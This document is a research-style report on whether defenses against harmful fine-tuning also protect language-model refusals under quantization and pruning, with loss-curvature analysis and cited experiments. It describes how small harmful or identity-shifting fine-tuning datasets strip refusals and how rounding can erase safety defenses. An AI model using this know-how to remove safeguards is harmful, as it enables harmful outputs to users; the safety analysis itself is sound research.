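# Do defenses against harmful fine-tuning also protect language model safety under quantization and pruning?

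## Safety training, harmful fine-tuning and model compression

Companies train their language models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and other people often change those weights later. Some fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Some compress it to run it on smaller or cheaper hardware, either by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization) or by setting many weights to zero (pruning). Both fine-tuning and compression can weaken refusal. Harmful fine-tuning, which is further training on data with harmful answers, removes a model's refusals whether or not anyone intends it to. Researchers have published a series of defenses against it since early 2024, but few have checked what those defenses do when someone compresses the model.

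### Refusal training and how fine-tuning undoes it

In the simplest safety training, a developer collects harmful questions, pairs each with a safe answer, and adjusts the model's weights until those answers become probable. Many developers add preference training, in which raters compare two answers to the same prompt and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The effect is rather shallow. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusal is mostly concentrated in the first few tokens (word pieces) of a reply and depends on a single direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. An open model will often continue a compliant reply if someone else supplies the opening words.

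Fine-tuning can use the same procedure as safety training, but with harmful examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10 to 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that got the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after five passes over ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples (five updates of its weights) and to 80.0% with a hundred.

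Fine-tuning examples can weaken safety without looking harmful. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten non-toxic conversations that gave it a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent" raised its harmfulness rate to 87.3%. Ordinary data also weakens safety, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

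Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, tracked the loss during harmful fine-tuning, which is high when the model gives the target text a low probability. They safety-trained Llama2-7B themselves, then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of sentences, with some harmful examples mixed in. Loss on the original safety data rose as they added more harmful examples. Training on harmful data alone also lowered the loss on harmful answers that the model had never seen, so the damage extends beyond the training examples. Accuracy on the sentiment task barely changed, so a user who checks only their own task would not notice the damage.

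### Who can fine-tune, and when a defense can act

In a fine-tuning service, the user uploads the training data and controls nothing else, while the provider runs the training and hosts the resulting model. The provider can screen the data, change the training method or repair the model afterwards. OpenAI is closing the service that Qi and colleagues attacked. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft also offers fine-tuning for several models, including open-weight models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

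Once a model's weights are openly released, anyone can download them and train the model in private, without the provider's involvement, choosing the data, the method and the number of steps. A lot of compression also happens after open release. Kaya notes that the chat models people run on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable, and that third parties often make them with a single command.

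Huang and colleagues sort defenses by when they act. Alignment-stage defenses, such as Vaccine, Booster, representation noising, circuit breakers and tamper-resistant training, change the safety training itself before release. Other defenses act during fine-tuning by keeping the weights close to the safety-trained model, freezing some layers, filtering the user's data or mixing safety examples into it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples cut the rate of replies graded most harmful from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. A third group of defenses repairs the damaged model after fine-tuning. Antidote, for example, looks for the weights responsible for harmful output and sets them to zero, which makes it a form of pruning.

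Of these, only alignment-stage defenses travel with released weights. A weight file contains the result of past training and nothing else. It cannot make the next person filter their data or run a repair step, and someone who wants the refusals gone has no reason to do either. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, concentrate on alignment-stage defenses for this reason. (Filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data would also leave its mark in the weights, but that happens before safety training starts.)

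Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, tuning each attack to the model. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For every model, at least one attack pushed harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while preserving at least 90% of the model's score on a general knowledge test. These defenses therefore don't make a model immune, and at best they make attacks more difficult.

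### Quantization

Developers usually store weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization replaces each one with the nearest of a small set of allowed values. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the basic operation, known as round-to-nearest, as

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹.

N is the number of bits, and the scale Δ is the gap between neighboring allowed values. With four bits, the allowed values are the sixteen whole numbers from −8 to 7, each multiplied by Δ. The file stores the whole number, and the software multiplies it by Δ when it uses the weight.

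Take four weights: 0.80, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.04. The largest is 0.80, so Δ is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by Δ | Stored integer | Value after rounding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 7 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

The first weight should map to 8, but the grid stops at 7, so the weight is reduced by a full step. The others change by less than half a step. The last column shows the weight perturbation, which is the difference between the modified weights and the released weights.

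One large weight makes the grid coarser for all the weights that share its scale. If the first weight had been 1.60, the step would have doubled and 0.12 would have been rounded to 0.20. Quantizers therefore divide each layer's weights into small groups, commonly of 64 or 128, and give each group its own scale. The main 4-bit format in Kaya's experiments uses groups of 64 and stores an offset as well as a scale, so the grid doesn't have to be centered on zero. Storing the scales and offsets brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

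All of this concerns only the weights. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The software converts the weights back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying. W8A8 rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. Rounding the weights is a fixed change to the model, whereas the error from rounding activations varies with every input and is not a weight perturbation.

Round-to-nearest rounds each weight independently, whereas *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) tries to preserve each layer's output. It runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model, records the layer's inputs X, and searches for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared difference between the layer's original and new outputs. GPTQ rounds the weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each one to offset the rounding error. A weight can therefore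 end up more than half a quantization step from its original value.

AWQ starts from the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest and can be identified by the size of their inputs. It multiplies the weights in those channels by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This leaves the exact product unchanged but reduces the rounding error that reaches the output. Lin and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, at 3 bits. Doubling the most important 1% of channels lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 23.54 to 11.92, against 10.86 for the unquantized model. Multiplying by four did slightly worse (12.36), because the enlarged weights widened the spacing of the rounding grid for the other weights. AWQ searches for the best factors on calibration data, which Lin and colleagues took from a pretraining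 dataset. That text presumably contains few refusals, and neither AWQ nor GPTQ has a term in its objective that specifically protects refusals.

### Pruning

Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning half of the four weights above would remove 0.12 and −0.04. The method works poorly on large language models because the inputs to their weights differ enormously in size, so a small weight on a large input can contribute more than a large weight on a small input.

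*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, which scores each weight by its magnitude times the norm of its input over the calibration data. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output separately, with no retraining. Suppose the inputs to the four weights have norms of 1, 1, 10 and 2. The scores are 0.80, 0.33, 1.20 and 0.08, so Wanda removes −0.33 and −0.04 and keeps 0.12. Zeroing two weights in every block of four, as here, is called the 2:4 pattern. Recent NVIDIA chips can multiply matrices faster when the zeros follow this pattern, but not when the zeros can fall anywhere.

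The example also shows why the size of a weight perturbation is a poor guide to its effect. Measured as straight-line distance, Wanda moves these weights by 0.33, magnitude pruning by 0.13 and rounding by 0.11. Yet Wanda disturbs the layer's output less than magnitude pruning does, because magnitude pruning removes the weight on the largest input.

### Measuring refusal

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. Harmful score, the usual measure in the papers on Vaccine and Booster, is the share of answers that a moderation model flags as harmful. Testers compute both by running a fixed list of harmful prompts through the model and labeling every reply. Lower values mean a safer model. Names and scales vary between papers. Qi and colleagues count the replies that GPT-4 gives the worst grade, and Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT,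 which scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is.

The labels contain errors. Huang and colleagues found that one widely used moderation model missed 7.71% of harmful texts and flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If those rates carry over to a model's replies, a true harmful share of 10% would be measured as about 12.5%, and a true share of 50% as about 48%, so the measured gap between a safe model and an unsafe one would be somewhat smaller than the true gap. Phrase matching, which looks for wording such as "I can't help", also makes mistakes. The classifier in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of pruned models, agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 responses, but an earlier version had missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe. Length limits can also affect the labels. Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens, and for one model's replies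 to prompts with a compliant opening, an AI judge found harm in 21.1% where human labels implied 38.3%. Many of those replies had only begun to comply when they were cut off.

Compression also complicates safety measurement, because a badly damaged model may produce gibberish. Phrase matching counts gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, while a moderation model would probably not flag it. Results on single prompts are also unreliable. Kaya found that 8-bit copies, which are almost identical to the original, changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts with no significant change in the overall rate. The comparison should therefore use the safety loss under compression, which is the rise in ASR or harmful score from the full-precision model to its compressed version. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that ordinary models can show such a loss with 4-bit weights.

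### From one weight perturbation to another

An alignment-stage defense prepares a model for the weight changes caused by fine-tuning on harmful data. Each step of that fine-tuning changes the weights to make harmful answers more likely. Compression rounds weights or sets them to zero, and these changes depend on the weights, the quantization grid and sometimes the calibration data, but not on harmful examples. If a defense keeps ASR low after harmful fine-tuning, does it also keep it low after compression?

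A defense protects a model under compression if the model loses less safety than it would with only ordinary safety training, so a fair test compares the two versions. Suppose quantization raises the rate of harmful responses from 2% to 12% in a defended model, and from 10% to 20% in the same model with ordinary safety training. The defended model is still safer, but the defense did not reduce the safety loss from quantization, since both rates rose by ten percentage points.

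*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that there is no reliable way to certify that an aligned model stays aligned after quantization or local fine-tuning. Even the tests against harmful fine-tuning are narrow. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that experiments on defenses such as Vaccine and Booster mostly attack with harmful data similar to the data used to build those defenses. Few studies test the defenses directly under compression, so much of the evidence comes from related methods such as unlearning, which trains a model to lose specified knowledge, or from reasoning about how each defense works.

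## When resistance to one weight change implies resistance to another

Fine-tuning or compression changes a model's released weights from w to w + d, where the perturbation d has a direction and a length. Whether a defense against one kind of perturbation also works against the other depends on how the loss responds to each, which we can compare using a standard approximation from calculus.

### How the loss responds to a small change

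Let L(w) be the model's average loss on safe answers to harmful prompts, which is low when the model makes refusals probable. For a small perturbation d,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

L(w) is the loss before the change. The gradient g is a list of slopes, one per weight, and g·d is the sum of each slope times the change in that weight. This term is positive if the perturbation moves the weights uphill and negative if it moves them downhill. Successful safety training moves the weights downhill until g is close to zero. It is rarely exactly zero in a released model, partly because developers also train on other data.

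The matrix H, or Hessian, records how each slope changes as each weight moves. It looks forbidding, since a model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, but there is always a set of perpendicular directions in which it becomes simple. In those directions the last term is

½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + … + λₙdₙ²),

where dᵢ is the distance moved in direction i and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. Doubling the length of a perturbation quadruples this term. Researchers usually estimate just two numbers from H: the largest curvature (the sharpness) and the sum of all the curvatures (the trace).

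The approximation leaves out higher-order terms, which matter more as d gets longer. L is also a training loss, and ASR or harmful score need not change in proportion to it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of several chat models. As the noise grew, scores based on probabilities changed smoothly, but scores based on the models' answers, including a safety score on harmful prompts, stayed flat over a range and then fell sharply. A compressed model can therefore have a higher L and still refuse as often as before, until the weight change is large enough that refusals drop sharply.

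### A model with 10,000 weights

Suppose a toy model with 10,000 weights sits exactly at a minimum, so g is zero. One direction has a curvature of 100 and the other 9,999 each have a curvature of 0.01, so the trace is about 200.

A step of length 1 along the sharp direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 = 50. A random step of length 1 across all 10,000 directions has, on average, only one ten-thousandth of its squared length along the sharp one. It raises the loss by an average of 200 / 20,000 = 0.01, the trace divided by twice the number of weights.

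| Direction of the step | Cost at length 1 | Length needed for a cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the sharp direction | 50 | 1 |
| Random | 0.01 | about 70 |
| Along a flat direction | 0.005 | 100 |

The sharp step does 5,000 times as much damage as a random step of the same length. Damage grows with the square of length, so a random step has to be √5,000, or about 70, times as long to do equal damage.

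The toy model simplifies both fine-tuning and compression, but it captures the basic contrast between them. Harmful fine-tuning can do a lot of damage with a short step because it follows a harmful gradient. Compression doesn't follow that gradient, so it needs a much longer step to do as much damage.

### The case for transfer

If a defense keeps L low at every point within a distance r of the released weights, it also keeps L low after any compression method that moves the weights by no more than r, because the compressed weights are one of those points.

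This condition is hard to meet. If a rise in loss of 0.5 is acceptable in the toy model, the sharp direction limits r to 0.1, even though random steps stay within that tolerance up to a length of about 7. To meet the condition at r = 7, a defense would have to flatten the sharp direction almost completely. No training method can check every perturbation, so defenses train against a sample of them. Sharpness-aware training, for instance, searches for the worst nearby perturbation and lowers the loss there.

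Chen and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem, using a technique from research on adversarial inputs. Take a model with random noise of standard deviation σ added to each weight, and let p be its average safety score, from 0 to 1. If someone then moves the underlying weights by any perturbation d, the noisy model still scores on average at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ),

where ‖d‖ is the length of d and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, they established a score of at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003.

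With those numbers, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once ‖d‖, the length of the whole perturbation across some 7 billion weights, reaches 0.0038. The added noise has a length of about 250, and the model stays mostly safe under it. Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as loose, and it is far too loose to certify a quantized model. The gap between 0.0038 and 250 shows how much smaller the tolerated perturbation is when the guarantee must cover the worst direction instead of a random one.

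There is some evidence that the two kinds of robustness go together, though this isn't guaranteed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a measure called VISAGE, which averages a model's safety margin over perturbations in 100 random directions. Models with higher VISAGE scores needed more harmful data before they stopped refusing harmful requests. Chen and colleagues also pretrained a small GPT-2 model (127 million weights) while adding random noise to its weights. It lost less ability than a normally trained copy both when they later added noise and when they fine-tuned it. The experiment measured general abilities because this kind of model isn't trained to refuse requests.

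Both results concern the transfer of resistance from random perturbations to fine-tuning. For the defenses in this report to protect compressed models, resistance would have to transfer in the opposite direction, from harmful fine-tuning to compression, which is harder to achieve.

### A defense may guard only the directions of harmful gradients

Most of these defenses simulate an attack during training. They compute the gradient on harmful examples, estimate the effect of a step along it, and adjust the weights so that the step does less damage. This can flatten the loss in a few directions in weight space without flattening it in the others.

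Suppose a defense cuts the toy model's sharp curvature from 100 to 1. An attack step along that direction now raises the loss by 0.5 instead of 50, a hundredfold improvement. But the trace only falls from about 200 to about 101, so the expected loss increase from a random error only halves, from 0.010 to 0.005. If the defense also raised the other curvatures from 0.01 to 0.03, a random error would raise the loss by 0.015 on average, which is worse than with no defense. Some tamper-resistant methods deliberately raise curvature to make later training harder.

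In real models, harmful fine-tuning appears to follow unusual directions. Chen and colleagues took the weight changes from three kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, scaled them to the same length as their random perturbations, and measured the model's abilities at points along each one. Moving toward an official long-context version of the model affected it much like moving in a random direction, and safety survived over a similar range. The range was narrower for the change from one pass over Alpaca. Along the direction from ten steps of training on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while math, coding and general knowledge were preserved. The worst direction they found by direct search destroyed every ability at the smallest step they tried.

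Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a general version of the toy calculation. For a random step of length η in a model with n weights, the expected rise in the safety loss is

η² × trace(F) / 2n,

plus terms of order η³. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move. It takes the place of H here because Springer and colleagues assume that safety training has succeeded perfectly, so that the model's answers match the intended ones exactly. (An appendix replaces this with a weaker condition.) If only k directions are sensitive, a random step has about k/n of its squared length in them. For a model with billions of weights, this suggests that fine-tuning on an unrelated task should be harmless.

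It often isn't, and Springer and colleagues give several reasons. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of its own loss, so its steps are not random. If that gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, damage begins at once and grows with the square of training time. Even without any initial overlap, the path can bend. After a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t·h + ½t²·Jh,

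where h is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and J is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The first part may avoid the sensitive directions while the second part points into them. The distance moved in those directions then grows with t², and the damage with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by 16. The sensitive directions can also rotate as the weights change, so a defense that protects the original ones may end up guarding the wrong place.

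The experiments support parts of this account. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models and had an AI judge rate the harmfulness of their replies from 1 to 5. Training all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B on 100 grade-school math problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42, while the same data raised Llama-3.2-3B's score only from 1.11 to 1.38. Harmful data raised their scores to 3.98 and 4.51, respectively. An estimate of how much each update overlapped with the sensitive directions mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones, but it failed for LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

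They also found that a few directions held most of the curvature. However, they computed F from only 100 safe answers. If each answer contributes one gradient, F has at most 100 nonzero curvatures in any model, so some of the concentration comes from the method. They did not test the t⁴ law directly.

Most of these objections to the random model don't apply to compression. Rounding changes the weights in a single step, so there is no training path that could curve, and no harmful gradient drives the change. The theorem should therefore describe compression better than it describes fine-tuning. Under the theorem, the quantity that matters is the trace, to which every direction contributes, multiplied by the squared length of the step.

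### Compression error can be much longer

A defense that simulates short harmful steps has only been trained near the released weights. Compression may land far outside that region.

*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.996 between original weights and their versions in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA. This corresponds to a rounding error about 9% as long as the weight vector. For example, a vector of 7 billion weights with a typical size of 0.02 would have a length of about 1,700, and its rounding error would have a length of about 150.

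In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas, which moved the weights by a total of about 5.7. By these figures, 4-bit rounding moves the weights about 26 times as far as this fine-tuning did. The longer perturbation can still do less harm. In the toy model, a random step of length 26 raises the loss by about 7, while a step of length 1 in the sharp direction raises it by 50. But a defense trained only on steps of length 1 provides no evidence about what happens at length 26, where the neglected higher-order terms may dominate.

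The illustration also suggests that ordinary models would keep most of their refusals after 4-bit quantization if rounding error behaved like random noise. An error of 9% on weights of size 0.02 is about 0.0018 per weight. Qwen2.5-7B kept a safety score of at least 0.9 under more random noise than that, 0.003 per weight. The error is larger at 3 bits, where the grid is about twice as coarse, and pruning half of the weights can produce an even larger one.

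How well a model tolerates rounding depends on its training as well as on how far rounding moves the weights. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* compares trained models with randomly initialized ones whose weights have closely matched rounding errors. The errors in the hidden activations grow more slowly in the trained models, partly because the new error from each block of layers tends to cancel some of the error from earlier blocks.

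In a more troubling example, Masud and Shefa trained models on number sequences written by a copy of Qwen that had been told to love pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, yet the trained models gave "panda" as their favorite animal with a probability of 53% to 56%, compared with 17% for control models trained on neutral sequences. They then quantized the models to 4 bits with two common methods, HQQ and NF4, whose errors differed in length by about 4%. HQQ raised the probability to 61–67% and NF4 lowered it to 28–30%, while the controls barely changed.

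To find out why, Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors among the weights within each group of 64. This kept the size of every error and changed only which weight received it. The preference relative to the controls ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength across HQQ's own errors, a sign-reversed copy and four shuffles.

The first-order term g·d is a plausible explanation. The panda preference was only partly learned, so the probability of "panda" had a slope at the trained weights, and a perturbation could raise or lower it depending on the perturbation's direction. HQQ's errors strengthened the preference to 1.33–1.40 times its original strength, and reversing the sign of every error did weaken it, to 0.90 times. The first-order term alone would have made the decrease as large as the increase, so curvature or higher-order terms must also have contributed.

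Partly learned refusals may be similarly unpredictable, but this study doesn't show that they are, because it covered only one harmless preference in one model. Models trained on text that openly mentioned pandas were less sensitive, with results ranging from 0.64 to 1.19 under the same rearrangements. Masud and Shefa could not tell whether this was because of the kind of training or because that training was shorter and changed the weights by a different amount.

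### Rounding can erase the defense itself

The argument so far assumes that the defense survives compression. But a defense is itself a small change to the weights, and coarse quantization may round it away.

Suppose ordinary safety training would have left a weight at 0.031, and the defense moves it to 0.033. If quantization rounds weights to the nearest multiple of 0.02, both values become 0.04, and the defense's change to that weight is lost. Pruning can also remove the change by setting the weight to zero.

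However, rounding does not always remove small changes. If the defense had moved the weight from 0.029 to 0.031, the rounded value would have gone from 0.02 to 0.04, ten times the intended change. When the original weights lie at arbitrary positions between grid points, a change of 0.002 pushes about one weight in ten across a rounding boundary. After rounding, those weights change by 0.02 and the rest don't change, so the average change is still 0.002.

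Measurements by Masud and Shefa are consistent with this. Their fine-tuning changed each weight, on average, by far less than a 4-bit step. They quantized the models before and after fine-tuning and compared the difference between the two quantized models with the original, unrounded change. More than 99% of the change survived along its original direction under both HQQ and NF4, but NF4 still removed about 70% of the learned preference. So a change can survive on average while the added rounding noise disrupts the behavior that depended on it.

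Rounding can undo fine-tuning, however, when the original weights already lie on the grid. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weight that starts at 5.0 and moves to 5.3 during fine-tuning. Rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 5.0. If every weight started on a whole number and moved by less than 0.5, rounding would undo the fine-tuning entirely.

In a related experiment, researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to answer in a particular conversational style, and rated the style from 0 to 2. They then quantized the fine-tuned model to FP8, an 8-bit format.

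| Version of DeepSeek-V3 | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| After fine-tuning, 16-bit | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| FP8, default scale for each block of weights | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| FP8, scale chosen to minimize weight error (worst result) | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| FP8, scale chosen to preserve the fine-tuning change (best result) | 1.761 | 1.438 |

Choosing the scale that minimized the rounding error nearly restored the original model's style. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a general bias of quantization toward the original model, but the reason may be more specific. DeepSeek released the V3 weights in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted them to 16 bits before fine-tuning, so the original weights already lay on an FP8 grid. A search for the smallest error would tend to find that grid again. The experiment shows that rounding can erase fine-tuning even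 at 8 bits, but the effect is probably weaker for a model whose weights were never quantized before.

A defense could be vulnerable in the same way, particularly if its developer applies it to a model originally released at low precision. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a related finding from unlearning, that up to 83% of the removed information returned after quantization.

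Erasing the defense doesn't necessarily make a compressed model unsafe. If rounding removes only what the defense added, the model should be about as safe as one with only ordinary safety training. But its ASR may rise more than the ordinary model's because its ASR was lower before compression.

### Do flatter models quantize better?

If curvature matters as much as the expansion suggests, models in flatter regions should lose less when quantized. Two studies of ordinary pretraining seem to disagree on this. Both measured how well quantized models predict text, but neither measured refusals.

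Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantized hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from six open training efforts. The models had up to 32 billion weights and had trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They measured the relative rise in loss after GPTQ quantization to 3 and 4 bits. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, this rise changed little over about ten trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps). It increased sharply when the developers reduced the learning rate at the end of training, even though the full-precision model was still improving.

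Because many things change during a long training run, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own models with 160 million weights. Runs of about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens had similar quantization errors once the learning rate had fallen, so the amount of data was not the main cause. Higher peak learning rates led to lower quantization error, even among runs with similar full-precision loss.

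Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then estimated the curvature. Both the sharpness and the trace rose sharply as the learning rate fell. Both were lower in models trained with higher peak learning rates, which means the region around those models was flatter. Those models were farther from their quantized versions, yet lost less from quantization. This is good evidence that curvature can matter more than the size of the weight change. However, the researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they measured curvature only in the small models.

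Armstrong (2026) argues in *When Flat Minima Fail* that flatness is not enough. Armstrong tested all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160m, a small model whose developers saved the weights throughout training. The test compared perplexity before and after plain 4-bit rounding in groups of 128, without calibration data.

| Training step | Full-precision perplexity | Rise at 4 bits | Rise at 8 bits | Learning rate, share of maximum |
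|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% | 57% |
| 77,000 | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% | 29% |
| 120,000 | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% | 16% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% | 10% |

The full-precision model stopped improving at step 77,000 and hardly changed afterward, but its 4-bit version collapsed. Armstrong concludes that a model can sit in a flat region of the loss landscape and still be incompatible with a 4-bit grid. On this account, updates after convergence cause the collapse by moving weights to positions between grid points where they round badly, and the slight degradation at 8 bits shows that the problem is specific to coarse grids.

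But Armstrong asserts that the sharpness was near zero without reporting any measurement of curvature. During the collapse, the learning rate fell from half its maximum to a tenth of it. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that curvature rises under these same conditions in models of the same size and design, so Pythia-160m may not have been in a flat region.

The 8-bit results also roughly fit the second-order term. Sixteen levels have 15 gaps between them and 256 levels have 255, so over the same range an 8-bit grid is 17 times finer than a 4-bit one. Its error should be about 17 times smaller and, because the second-order term depends on the square of the error, do about 17² = 289 times less damage. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the final perplexity rises of 517.1% at 4 bits and 0.79% at 8 bits correspond to rises in loss of 1.82 and 0.0079. The ratio between them is about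 230, which is close to the prediction. Some shortfall is expected because the 8-bit test used one scale for each whole row of weights, making its grid somewhat coarser. The damage at 8 bits also grew about sevenfold between steps 70,000 and 143,000. The 8-bit model therefore seems to have the same problem on a much smaller scale, and increasing curvature could explain both columns.

Another of Armstrong's experiments casts some doubt on the idea that high learning rates always lead to flatter regions that quantize better. Armstrong continued training from the checkpoint at step 70,000 for 30,000 steps with different learning rate schedules. Repeatedly resetting the learning rate to its maximum led to a 4-bit rise of 16.7%, compared with 12.3% for the original schedule. However, these runs used about 8,000 tokens per step, while the original used about 2 million, and the control run never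 reproduced the collapse seen in the original model, whose 4-bit rise had already reached 47.0% at the same step.

On balance, the evidence suggests that curvature affects how much damage quantization does. Armstrong's collapse is a reason not to infer flatness from a stable full-precision score. The same applies to safety, because a defended model with a very low ASR at full precision may be in either a flat region or a sharp one.

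### What to expect from the defenses

If this reasoning is right, a defense should reduce the safety loss under compression only if it keeps the loss low for weight perturbations that are as large as compression error and don't follow harmful gradients, and only if its own weight change survives rounding. Defenses that train only against short harmful steps should therefore help much more against harmful fine-tuning than against compression. After 4-bit quantization, their ASR should rise about as much as that of the same model with ordinary safety training. ASR should rise less than in the ordinary model for defenses that flatten the loss in many directions, and more for defenses that raise curvature.

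Tests at 8 bits will rarely show the difference, because the quantization error is so small that neither version should lose much safety. The difference should become clearer at 4 bits and below, or under heavy pruning. The prediction is wrong if a defense trained only on harmful gradients preserves clearly more safety at 4 bits than ordinary safety training does, or if a defense that flattens the loss broadly makes no difference at 4 bits.

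## How much refusal ordinary models lose when compressed

We can judge whether a defense helps under compression by comparing the defended model with an ordinary safety-trained one. With 8-bit weights, an ordinary model usually loses too little refusal to measure. With 4-bit weights, refusal rates typically change by a few percentage points, sometimes upward, but some quantized models lose far more. Pruning half of the weights or removing whole layers can do more damage.

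### Two small Qwen3 models

*Jagged Robustness* (November 2026) quantized two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. It tested each version on SORRY-Bench, a collection of prompts that a model should refuse, and used another language model to label the replies.

| Version | Qwen3-4B complies (300 prompts) | Qwen3-1.7B complies (450 prompts) | Qwen3-1.7B is incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
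| 16-bit | 14.67% | 56.67% | 3.11% |
| INT8 | 13.33% | 59.78% | 3.78% |
| AWQ | 11.00% | 60.22% | 7.55% |
| INT4 | 19.00% | 77.56% | 42% |

For the 4B model, plain 4-bit rounding (INT4) raised the number of compliant replies from 44 to 57, or by 4.33 percentage points. If we treat the two versions as separate samples of 300, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.168 × 0.832 × 2/300) ≈ 0.031,

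where 0.168 is the compliance rate of both versions combined. The rise is only 1.4 standard errors (p ≈ 0.16), and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to +10.3 points. AWQ lowered the count by almost as much, from 44 to 33, and that is similarly weak evidence that AWQ makes the model safer.

Both versions answered the same prompts, so a paired test, which uses only the prompts whose label changed, would be more sensitive. A net change of 13 would be significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 40 of the 300 labels had changed. *Jagged Robustness* doesn't report how many did. In the two cases where Kaya found a clear 4-bit effect, 17% and 18% of labels changed, and either rate would mean more than 50 changed labels here. The 4.33-point rise is therefore probably within sampling error.

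Another comparison in the same study gives stronger evidence that INT4 weakens this model's refusals. On 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, compliance rose from 35.92% at full precision to 44.13% with INT4, a difference of 2.4 standard errors, when responses were scored by a judge model trained for the benchmark. But the full-precision model's compliance rate was more than twice as high with this judge as with the first, a gap much larger than any effect of quantization on the 4B model.

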